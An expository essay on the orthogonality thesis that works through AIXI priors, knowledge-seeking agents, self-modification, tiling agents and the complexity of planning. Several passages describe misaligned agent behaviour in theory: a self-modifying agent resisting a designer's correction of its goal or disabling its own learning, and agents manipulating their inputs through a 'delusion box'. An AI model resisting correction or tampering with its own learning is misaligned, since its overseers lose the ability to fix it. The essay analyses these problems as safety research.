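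### The goal decides what the agent finds out

The robot that wants to be in B assigns an 80% probability to the door being open. It stays where it is, and after a hundred steps the probability is still 80%, because both candidate environments produce the same observations for a robot that never tries the door. A robot that wants to be in C tries the door on its first move and learns whether it is open. The two robots started with the same world model and differ only in their utility function u.

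This ignorance doesn't matter for the robot in B until somebody gives it a new goal. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, in general, AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but not necessarily of those it doesn't take. This can also reduce the reward that the reward-seeking agent itself receives. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that in some computable environments AIXI's performance never approaches the best possible.

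Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* instead describes an agent that has no reward and whose goal is to explore its world completely. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) defines one version with the utility −log ξ(h), so the agent prefers histories it considered improbable. Trying the door gives the robot an expected surprise of 0.72 bits and staying gives it none, so it tries the door.

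This goes wrong in a world with randomness. If room A contains a machine that flips a fair coin at every step, each flip is worth a full bit, and the robot would rather watch the coin than try the door. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, correct this with an agent called KL-KSA, which values only information about which environment it is in. The coin flips are then worth nothing, while the door is still worth 0.72 bits. They show that this agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids traps it could never leave.

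Knowledge-seekers also have no incentive to manipulate their own inputs, unlike agents with some other goals. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives four kinds of agent a "delusion box" that lets them control their own inputs. The box undermines the utility functions of the agents that seek reward, a goal state or correct predictions, but the knowledge-seeker behaves as intended. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation, Orseau explains that an agent learns nothing from inputs it writes itself because it already knows what they will contain.

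Arbital argues that an agent can get the advantages of curiosity without a separate desire for knowledge, because a paperclip maximiser that understands how research leads to paperclips will do the research anyway. AIXI works this way, since its formula already accounts for what the agent could do with the information. But it explores only when its prior makes exploring look worthwhile.

U is also hard to separate from M in the knowledge-seeker, because its utility function contains ξ. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of these agents, calls knowledge an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior". Changing this agent's beliefs therefore changes its preferences over histories.

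### A prior that stops exploration

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter argued that AIXI could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent. "Unbiased" turned out to be an important qualifier, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction, since changing it adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

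Their proof starts with any computable policy, for example "always stay in B". They construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows the policy, and pays zero reward forever after the first deviation. They call this outcome hell. They then build a new mixture:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu_{\text{hell}} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a legitimate universal prior, because it gives every candidate some positive weight. As long as the agent obeys, the two parts of ξ′ predict the same percepts, so the hell environment's share of the weight stays at 1/(1 + ε). With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects more than ε from obeying.

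With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that leaving B leads to hell. If B gives a reward of 0.1 per step and C gives 1, the agent never leaves B and gets a tenth of the reward it could have had, despite its unlimited computing power. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In another of their examples, an agent gets a point for each bit it predicts correctly, but the prior makes it follow a policy that gets every third bit right. The agent scores 1/3, less than it would get by guessing at random.

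A passive predictor would escape such a prior because it receives the same data whatever it believes, but AIXI has to act to get the data that would correct it. By the usual measure, the rigged prior isn't very far from an ordinary one. For ε = 0.01, programs written for the ordinary machine need only about seven extra bits to run on the rigged machine. Translating programs in the other direction takes more bits, because the extra bits have to describe the dogma itself. Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but they have no criterion for identifying the natural ones.

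The effect of a dogmatic prior depends on the goal. Suppose the robot in B has the same prior ξ′ but wants as little reward as possible. The prior assigns 99% probability to leaving B bringing zero reward forever, so the robot leaves at once and discovers that there is no hell. The robot that wants as much reward as possible stays in B and never learns this, although both robots plan perfectly.

Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior, as long as the agent keeps to that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann explained any behaviour with any reward function by choosing a suitable planner. Leike and Hutter assume a perfect planner and choose the prior instead, with nearly the same result.

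One remedy is to add deliberate exploration. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores enough for its average performance to approach the optimum under any universal prior. But it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by entering a trap, where no action makes any difference and so every action is optimal. The knowledge-seeker avoids traps, but does so by giving up every other goal.

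### Scoring an agent that ignores rewards

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define intelligence itself. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V is the expected total reward of the policy π in μ. AIXI gets the highest possible score. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well only in an environment that has little weight in the sum.

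The weights have attracted most of the criticism. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet these contribute almost nothing to an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, to justify the weights. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple reference machines to have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. But Leike and Hutter show that, with a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the test uses another. These machines are artificial, so Legg and Hutter's expectation may hold for ordinary ones, though nobody has proved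 it.

The rewards matter more than the weights for whether goals and ability are independent. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent but decided against it because each agent would then have only one goal. They instead put the goal in the environment and use the reward to tell the agent how well it is doing. A superb planner that cared only about its own fixed goal and ignored the reward would get reward only in environments that happened to reward what it was going to do anyway.

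Alexander and Hutter calculate the score for a version that allows punishments, with rewards between −1 and 1. Their reference machine gives each environment the same complexity as its mirror image, in which every reward has the opposite sign. The robot that sits in B behaves identically in both, so if it earns 0.5 in one, it loses 0.5 in the other. The two environments in each pair have equal weight, so these results cancel. An agent that ignores rewards therefore scores 0 however well it plans, as does an agent that repeats a single action forever.

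An agent that uses AIXI's full ability to collect punishments gets the lowest possible score. Alexander and Hutter consider taking the absolute value of the score, which would rank that agent equal to AIXI but leave the reward-ignoring planner at 0. The planner can get a better score only if its actions depend on the rewards. It might have its own reasons to respond to them, for example if the people who give the rewards also decide whether to keep it running.

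If "intelligence" means Υ, the orthogonality thesis is false by definition, since a high score requires the agent to pursue reward. Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which the reward-ignoring planner has in full. To measure that skill, a tester would have to score the agent by its own goal, or give the same planner many different goals and see how well it serves each. The tester can give different goals to the utility version of AIXI, but not to a finished policy with a fixed goal. The tester may also be unable to score that policy by its own goal, because its percepts may not reveal what the goal is. Legg and Hutter say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They made it part of the environment because that was sufficient for their purposes.

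## Agents whose goals can be read or rewritten

AIXI's utility function is outside the environment AIXI acts on, so nothing in that environment can read or change it. The outcome is E(a), where a is the agent's actions and E is the environment's response to them. For example, a robot that moves right from B ends up in C, whatever its goal is.

Now suppose that a guard at the door to C reads each robot's utility function and lets a robot through only if it gains nothing from being in C. The outcome, E(a, U), then depends on the robot's utility function U as well as on a. If a robot in B moves right, it enters C if it wants to be in B, but stays in B if it wants to be in C. A robot that wants to be in C scores 0 on each of its nine two-step plans, even if it plans perfectly and knows all about the guard.

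A guard can also change the result of the test of the strong thesis that compared a robot that values patrolling for its own sake with one that patrols for tokens. If he admits only robots that work for tokens, the other robot patrols worse with the same M and c. But the patrol is no harder to plan, and a guard with the opposite preference would reverse the result. Guards threaten independence more seriously if they tend to favour the same goals, or if agents change their goals to please them.

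### Changing a goal in order to serve it

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that agents would modify their own utility functions. Their main example is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with general rather than specialised abilities, whose only goal is to make paperclips and which has to deal with other agents.

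In one of their games, Alice can be nice or mean, and the AGI promises her a reward for being nice. Suppose her niceness is worth 10 paperclips to the AGI and giving the reward uses up 3. Once Alice has been nice, a paperclip maximiser has no reason to give the reward. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AGI gets nothing. If the AGI first rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 5 paperclips, and Alice can see the change, it will keep its promise and Alice will be nice. The AGI then ends up with 7 paperclips, so changing the goal was the right decision by the standard of the old goal.

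Miller and colleagues give three conditions that are likely to cover most cases in which an agent would change its own utility function. The agent expects the change to lead to better outcomes as judged by its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. They argue that this conflicts with orthogonality because a more intelligent AGI understands game theory better and will choose different changes than a less intelligent one, so its final goal depends on its intelligence.

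The best change varies from game to game. Visible honesty helped the AGI with Alice, but it would be a mistake in another example, where the AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one and raids the fields if it can't tell which it faces. Suppose a raid lowers the AGI's payoff by 2 and losing the castle lowers it by 10. If everyone knows that the AGI lies, the attacker ignores its announcements and always raids, so the AGI loses 2 every time. An AGI that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. It then loses the castle half the time, for an average loss of 5.

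A series of goal changes can also leave an agent working against its original goal, even if each change seemed sensible when it was made. An AGI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks might agree to value both equally, because each expects the alliance to produce more of what it wants. A stronger AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips under their mixed utility function, and the former paperclip maximiser now works to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that was a loss under its original goal, but its allies would then have trusted it less.

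Miller and colleagues expect the pressure on goals to be strongest when many AGIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive and fail to coordinate. If an AGI gets more resources by devoting a larger share p of its utility function to influencing others, competition pushes p towards 1 and the original goals almost disappear. The survivors may end up with nearly the same goal, but if an aggressive utility function does best against passive ones and worst against another aggressive one, both kinds can persist.

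The paper acknowledges that its examples refute the claim that nearly every goal is compatible with nearly every level of intelligence in any environment, but not the claim that for nearly every such pair there is some environment in which the two are compatible. (The paper calls these claims strong and weak orthogonality, but they differ from Yudkowsky's strong and weak theses.) It accepts the full orthogonality thesis for an AGI far more powerful than everyone around it, because such an AGI has no need to please anyone.

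Alice wants to know only whether the AGI will pay, not what its utility function is. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses updateless decision theory (UDT), introduced by Wei Dai, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. An AGI using UDT would pay Alice with its paperclip goal unchanged, as long as she could see how it makes decisions. Changing how the AGI plans would therefore have the same effect here as changing its goal. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of decision theory probably matters but leave it aside. UDT wouldn't help the AGIs in their competitive world, where they stipulate that an AGI can reliably signal cooperation only through its utility function.

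### How an agent judges its future self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider an agent that can rewrite itself when nobody is watching. Each action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the utility function the agent will have at the next step. They compare three ways of evaluating such actions:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then.
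- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on following its present policy.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what it will actually do after the change.

The realistic agent's value for an action a at step t, after history h, is

$$Q^{\text{re}}_t(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\,\Big|\,h,a\Big]$$

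where h<sub>k</sub> is the history up to step k, γ is the discount factor, and "re" marks predictions that take the rewriting into account. The subscript on u stays at t, so later utility functions affect what the agent does but not how it scores the results.

Suppose the robot starts in A, gets a point for every step that ends in C, and discounts by half at each step. Moving right twice and then staying gives 0 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which adds up to 1. While making its first move, the robot could rewrite its utility function to give a point for every step, whichever room it ends in. Assume that a robot with no preference between rooms stays where it is.

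| Way of evaluating | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 | 2 |
| Ignorant | 1 | 1 |
| Realistic | 1 | 0 |

The hedonistic robot rewrites its goal. The ignorant robot is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident. Only the realistic robot predicts that if it rewrote its goal, it would stop in B and never reach C, so it keeps its goal.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to also chooses optimal actions by its original utility function. Switching to a policy that might act worse has a lower expected value, so an optimal agent doesn't do it. Bill Hibbard had shown earlier that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, along the course of action the agent actually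 takes.

The original utility function U can be almost anything. This matters because Yudkowsky would count any extra work needed to keep an agent pursuing U against the strong thesis. In this model, the designer only has to make the agent evaluate the future realistically. She needn't add a penalty for self-modification or do anything else that depends on the goal. But the theorem requires that neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions of its percepts depend on the modifications, which rules out anyone reading U. The paperclip maximiser facing Alice also evaluates the future realistically, since it foresees the effects of changing its goal and judges them by its present goal. It still makes the change, because its environment responds to it.

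This stability has drawbacks. If the designer wrote the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist her attempts to correct it. If she gave it a goal that changes as the agent learns what people want, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any exploration she added to help it overcome a bad prior.

### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

The realistic agent knows exactly what each modification will do. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor can't know this, because if it could predict all the successor's choices, it could make them itself. It has to rely on general facts about how the successor reasons. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that act only on proof. They called them tiling agents because the design should repeat from one agent to the next, like tiles on a floor.

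Suppose a robot M1 takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action achieves a goal G. It is considering switching on M2, a faster robot that follows the same rule and also uses T. M1 can't list everything M2 will do, so it needs the general principle that whenever M2 proves an action achieves G, the action really does. Write φ for "this action achieves G" and □φ for "T proves φ". M1 then has to prove □φ → φ for every action M2 might take. Löb's theorem gets in the way:

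$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

T can therefore prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it already proves φ. If T proved this implication for every φ, it would also prove that every action achieves G, including actions that don't. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. M1 can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system, if T proves that system sound, but each later successor would need a still weaker one.

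The theorem holds whether G is making paperclips or running patrols. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to self-referential sentences combined with three rules found in standard logics of knowledge. Under these rules, an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, knows that it knows whatever it knows, and knows everything the logic proves. None of these rules involves a goal. An agent paid to achieve G would face the same obstacle when it built a successor, so the obstacle doesn't make pursuing G for its own sake any harder than pursuing it for pay.

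The content of the goal affects how much M1 has to assume about M2. For the goal "never enter room A", in a corridor that T can simulate step by step, M1 only has to assume that M2's system is consistent. If a plan leads into A, simulating it up to the step where it enters A proves this, so a consistent system can't also prove that the plan stays out. The goal "enter C eventually" requires a stronger assumption. If a plan never reaches C, no finite simulation will show this, and a consistent system could still wrongly prove that the plan gets there. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can't prove even its own consistency, so M1 can't justify switching on M2 for either goal.

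There are ways around the obstacle. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that certain proof-based agents can tile in environments about which they can prove some basic properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) adds that causal graphs, which map what affects what, are one such environment if they have a specific structure. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions the focus on proof, arguing that a proof about the outside world starts from an assumed prior and so is no more reliable than a statistical estimate.

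Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues build on this with several theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. One theorem covers a version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If both policies have the same expected utility, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

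They assume this equality and call it policy fairness. It means that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it leads to. They think every tiling theorem needs a similar assumption, since otherwise the environment could punish agents for tiling.

An agent that chooses its whole policy at once doesn't really have to trust a later self. Another of their theorems covers agents that choose one action at a time, but the agent must know how good its best later action will be before knowing which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Extending the results to agents with limited computation remains a conjecture. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, point to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or disproving them, as a way for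 agents to reason about improved versions of themselves. Demski and colleagues also start from logical induction, but find that it doesn't yet support a suitable version of UDT.

### Goals about the agent itself

Policy fairness can also fail when nobody reads the agent's goal, if the goal is about how the agent thinks. A familiar example is Bostrom's mind that wants to be stupid, since being able to pursue that goal well counts against achieving it.

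Other goals of this kind reward ability. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, describe an agent as a finite machine running inside a larger computation, such as a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that update by simple rules. They propose an objective called interactivity:

$$I_T = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

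Here "future" is the agent's next T steps of inputs and outputs, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces them, either without or with the past as input. A robot that always stays in B scores almost nothing because its future is simple. One that moves at random scores almost nothing because its past doesn't help predict its future. A robot that made 1,000 random moves and now repeats them scores about 1,585 bits, but it needs about that much memory to repeat them. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits the interactivity it can reach.

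This K is generally uncomputable, so they replace it with the agent's own prediction errors. The score is then how much the agent reduces its error by continuing to learn, and it drops to zero if the agent's predictions stop changing. Two robots that make identical moves can now score differently because they predict differently, which violates policy fairness. The original definition depends only on inputs and outputs, so it is an ordinary utility function on histories. In experiments where agents observed only their own actions, a deep network with linear layers sustained its interactivity and gained from extra layers, while one with standard nonlinear units collapsed. A small agent, or one that has stopped learning, cannot pursue this goal well, but nothing prevents a highly capable agent from having it.

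Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Yudkowsky's version has a similar effect because it counts only the search for outward actions toward a goal's difficulty. The thesis is about using intelligence to achieve a goal, and that use is hard to separate from the goal when the goal is partly about the intelligence itself.

If the thesis left out only the goals that conflict with intelligence, it would be true by definition. Armstrong's rule avoids this because it also leaves out goals that suit an intelligent agent, such as becoming as intelligent as possible. But the rule sorts goals by what they mention, so it can miss such a conflict. "Keep room B below 20 degrees" doesn't mention intelligence, but if the robot's processor heats the room, thinking harder makes the goal harder to achieve.

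Policy fairness is a more principled test. A goal passes if two agents that behave identically but think differently would get the same score. The goal of the robot in the warm room fails, but it would pass if the robot's processor were somewhere else, so the test applies to a goal together with an environment. It needs no list of forbidden subjects. Applied strictly, it would exclude a great deal, because every physical computer uses energy and gives off heat. For most goals, these effects are tiny compared with what the agent's actions achieve, so independence can still hold as a good approximation.

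## Search under a budget: why some goals are harder to plan for

The robot in the warm room produces heat when it thinks. Thinking also takes every robot time, and how much depends on the goal. The corridor robot that could examine only 1,000 of its 3.5 billion plans did well or badly depending on whether its search order happened to suit its goal. Computer scientists have studied the difficulty of planning far more systematically, beginning with programs whose goals are about as easy to replace as goals can be.

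### Planning from a list of actions

In classical planning, a program receives a list of actions, a starting state and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, describes a state by the conditions that are true in it. An action has preconditions, which must be met for it to have any effect, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. The goal is a list of conditions that must be true or false at the end.

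The usual toy example is a table with blocks on it. Suppose block C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Moving C to the table requires that C is on A and nothing is on C. Afterwards, C is on the table and nothing is on A. A planner can return "C to the table, B onto C, A onto B". Someone who wants a different tower only has to change the two goal conditions. In the notation used so far, the actions belong to M, and U gives 1 to every history that ends in a state meeting the goal conditions and 0 to the rest.

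Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, showed that even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means that, in the worst case, it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). A world with n conditions has 2<sup>n</sup> states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through exponentially many of them. Most computer scientists believe that no program can solve all such problems in polynomial time, though nobody has proved it. Bylander's result applies to every planner, and it holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions.

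Bylander's proof constructs a planning world that simulates a computer with limited memory. The world's conditions record the symbol in each memory cell and the machine's state, and three actions together carry out one step of its program. The goal is the single condition "accept". Finding a plan for it means finding out whether the machine ever accepts its input, which may take an enormous number of steps. In the same world, the goal of leaving the first memory cell unchanged requires no actions. Both goals are one condition long, and the planner takes either as input in the same way.

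Bylander found that limiting the goal to a few conditions turns planning from hard to easy only when each action has at most one precondition. Suppose a door in the corridor opens only while the lamps in rooms A and B are both on. The single goal "door open" then turns into two goals, and each of those may turn into more. Conversely, a designer can add actions that merge any number of goals into one "supergoal".

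If each action has at most one precondition, the number of conditions to meet can't grow like this. A planner working backwards from a two-condition goal never has to track more than two conditions at a time. In a world with 100 conditions, there are 19,800 possible pairs of requirements, and the planner can search them all. For a ten-condition goal, there are about 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> combinations, still far fewer than the world's 10<sup>30</sup> states. With no limit on the number of conditions in the goal, the problem is PSPACE-complete again.

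A designer can also make a goal harder without noticing, by asking for a short plan. Anyone can build any arrangement of blocks by first putting every block on the table and then stacking from the bottom up. But if A is on B, B is on C and the goal is the same tower with D on top, this method takes five moves when one would do. Finding the fewest moves for every arrangement of blocks is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Changing U to subtract a little for each move is enough to turn the easy problem into the hard one. Similarly, when actions have no preconditions, finding some plan is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-complete.

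These are worst cases, and a particular robot may never encounter them. Bylander cites other work of his showing that most planning problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about which problems come up. He still considered the worst-case results discouraging for planners meant to work in any domain. He found three kinds of problem for which a planner can always decide quickly whether a plan exists, and each seems to need its own algorithm. The limit on goal conditions helps define one of them. Otherwise, restrictions on the actions make these problems easy.

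### When the planner sees only scores

A STRIPS planner can identify the individual conditions in its goal, such as "A on B", and look for actions that bring them about. A planner that can only submit whole plans and receive their scores is at a large disadvantage. Wolpert and Macready (1997) calculated the size of this disadvantage in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

Suppose there are three plans and a goal assigns each plan a score of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible goals. A planner that never repeats a plan fails to find a 1 in its first two tries only if both plans score 0. That happens for two of the eight goals, whichever two plans it tries, even if it sees the first score before choosing the second plan. If all eight goals are equally likely, every such planner therefore has a 3/4 chance of finding a 1 within two tries.

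If the scores never fall from one plan to the next, only four goals are possible, with scores 000, 001, 011 and 111. The planner's starting point then matters a great deal.

| Possible goals | Chance that plan 3 scores 1 | Chance that plan 1 scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The four whose scores never fall | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| The other four | 1/4 | 3/4 |

What a planner gains by starting with plan 3 in the second row, it loses in the third. Wolpert and Macready prove that this happens for any finite number of plans and possible scores. If d is the sequence of scores a search has seen after trying m different plans, then for any two searches a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub>,

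$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where f runs over every possible way of scoring the plans. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores seen comes out the same on average. A search that always moves towards higher scores finds good plans no faster, over all possible goals, than one that moves towards lower scores.

A planner that sees only scores can therefore do better than blind trial on one group of goals only by doing worse on the rest. Its designer has assumed, perhaps without realising, which goals it will be given. Wolpert and Macready show that its average performance depends on how well the search is "aligned" with the probabilities of the different problems, and they warn against generalising from good results on a few test problems.

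But the theorem doesn't rule out a good general planner, because the average includes a vast number of goals that nobody has. With scores of 0 or 1, a typical scoring of the corridor robot's 3.5 billion plans has no pattern and takes about 3.5 billion bits to write down. If the robot had 107 steps, a typical scoring would take more bits than Earth has atoms. Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis excludes goals of that size. The goals people write down are short and tend to give similar plans similar scores, so a planner can do well on those goals and lose only on patternless ones.

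The theorem also measures a search only by how many different plans it submits, so it doesn't cover methods that learn something from part of a plan. Wolpert and Macready explicitly exclude branch and bound, which discards every plan that shares a given beginning once that beginning scores too poorly. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover a STRIPS planner or the program that works backwards through the corridor, adding up points room by room.

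### A table of distances for one goal

Rubik's Cube has a well-known goal and only 18 possible moves, but about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements. In *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, Korf (1997) reported what he believed were the first solutions of minimum length for randomly scrambled cubes. Of his ten cubes, one needed 16 moves, three needed 17 and six needed 18.

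Korf's program tries every sequence of moves up to some length, and then raises the limit if none of them works. To skip sequences that can't succeed within the limit, it needs an estimate of the moves remaining that is never too high. Korf got such estimates by ignoring most of the cube. The eight corner pieces alone have 88,179,840 arrangements, few enough for the computer to work backwards from the solved cube and store how many moves each arrangement needs. Solving the whole cube takes at least as many moves as solving its corners. If the limit is 18 and the corners still need nine moves after the first ten, the program can abandon that sequence.

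Two further tables cover six edge pieces each, and the program uses the highest of the three tables' estimates. All three tables took about an hour to compute and fit into 82 megabytes. With them, an 18-move search took less than four weeks. Korf expected the same search to take more than 250 years with a simpler estimate based on how far each edge piece was from its place.

Korf also noticed that the number of positions examined in a search was roughly the number of arrangements of the cube divided by the number of table entries. This rule predicted about 250 billion positions per search, and his program examined about 350 billion on average. Grumser (2022) built nearly a terabyte of tables and found that the relation still held with tables about a thousand times larger than Korf's. More memory therefore makes search faster, but only for goals that can use the table. If the same relation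 applied to ten goals that couldn't share tables, a robot that divided its memory equally among them would take about ten times as long to plan for each as it would if it used all its memory for that goal.

Some goals can share. Korf says that the program has to compute its tables once for each goal state, but a little algebra avoids even that. Suppose someone wants a checkerboard pattern instead of a solved cube. Rename each piece after the place it occupies in the checkerboard, and the checkerboard becomes the solved cube under the new names, while every turn works as before. If s is the present arrangement, t is the target and e is the solved cube, each written as a function from pieces to places and orientations, then a sequence of turns m that satisfies ms = t also satisfies m(st<sup>−1</sup>) = e. The distances are therefore equal:

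$$d(s,t)=d(st^{-1},e)$$

One set of tables serves every arrangement the cube can reach, which makes some 43 quintillion different goals.

This trick doesn't help with a goal that fixes only part of the cube. If the robot only has to solve the corners, a cube with solved corners and scrambled edges already satisfies the goal, but the edge tables may put it eight moves away. Changing the goal in Korf's program without changing the tables would therefore make it discard short solutions. Building a new table takes far less computation than measuring the distance to every full arrangement that satisfies the goal and taking the smallest. If the goal is to put the four edge pieces of the top face in place, about 230 trillion full arrangements satisfy it, while the new table has to cover only the 190,080 combinations of places and orientations that four edge pieces can occupy.

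A stricter goal doesn't cause this problem. A robot that has to solve the cube without turning the front face needs at least as many moves as one that may turn every face, so the numbers in Korf's tables remain valid lower bounds, although they may be further below the number of moves required.

### Does the world supply the heuristics?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that goal-specific tables like these are less typical than they look. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on it. The process can also solve its own subproblems this way. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it might first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Such a process needs heuristics to be efficient, and Wentworth claims these depend heavily on the environment but relatively little on the goal.

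His main reason is that many heuristics come from relaxing a problem, which means dropping some of its constraints and using the solution to the easier problem to guide the search. If a traveller in a maze ignores the walls, the straight-line distance shows roughly which way to go, whatever the destination. Because the constraints come from the world, the same heuristic can help with different goals. Time, money and travel speed limit a person whether she is planning a holiday or a trip to the shops, so whatever helps her cope with a full calendar will help with both.

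Planning worlds do contain shortcuts of this kind. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives the example of a row of cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell is on if either it or its right-hand neighbour, but not both, was on at the step before. Otherwise it is off. Working out one cell's state after 1,024 steps by applying this rule takes 524,800 updates. But most of the intermediate cells cancel out, so the cell will be on if, and only if, either it or the cell 1,024 places to its right, but not both, was on at the start. A planner that knows this can use it for any goal about the row at that step, such as having one cell on or all of them off.

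The cube also supports Wentworth's claim, as long as the goals are complete arrangements. Korf's tables are solutions to a relaxed problem, the cube without most of its pieces, and relabelling the pieces lets the same tables work for any complete target. A partial goal needs a new table, but a program can make one the same way, by ignoring most of the pieces that the goal mentions, working backwards from the rest and storing the distances.

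STRIPS planners can also use a general recipe, which is to ignore the ways actions make conditions false. A block moved from the table onto another block then counts as being in both places. If all preconditions are positive, Bylander's results imply that a planner can quickly decide whether a plan exists in this simplified world. The recipe works for any list of positive goal conditions, although finding the shortest plan in the simplified world is still NP-complete.

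Whether Wentworth is right therefore depends on whether "heuristic" means the recipe for making a table or the table itself. The recipe can be nearly independent of the goal, but the table takes an hour to compute and works for only some goals. Wentworth treats stored solutions as a separate trick that speeds up search without steering it, but Korf's tables also steer it. A robot with a tight budget may find a plan in time if it already has the table, but not if it only knows how to make one.

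His examples are also similar, since driving to Seattle, crossing a maze and fitting a shopping trip into a calendar all involve getting from one state to another under the same few constraints. The patrol and the goal of staying in B differ more. They share a corridor, but an order of search that suits one is bad for the other. Knowing the corridor doesn't help with the 20-move lock if 19 correct moves have no more effect than none. The only useful heuristic is then information about the sequence itself.

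Wentworth claims that general-purpose search handles a broad range of goals in realistic environments, not that it can solve every problem with a short description. His claim is therefore partly about what the goals are like.

A planner can instead choose its heuristics by experience. Sunehag describes a search that tries out every routine up to a given length on a fixed set of tasks and keeps the one that needs the least work in total. The option of using no routine is always among the candidates, so the planner can't end up doing more work on those tasks overall. It may still do more work on one of them, and there is no guarantee for tasks outside the set. (The next section covers planners that learn from data.)

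### As tractable as the goal

Arbital states the strong orthogonality thesis as "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." The thesis therefore allows that some goals are intractable to plan for, such as forcing a SHA512 fingerprint to zero.

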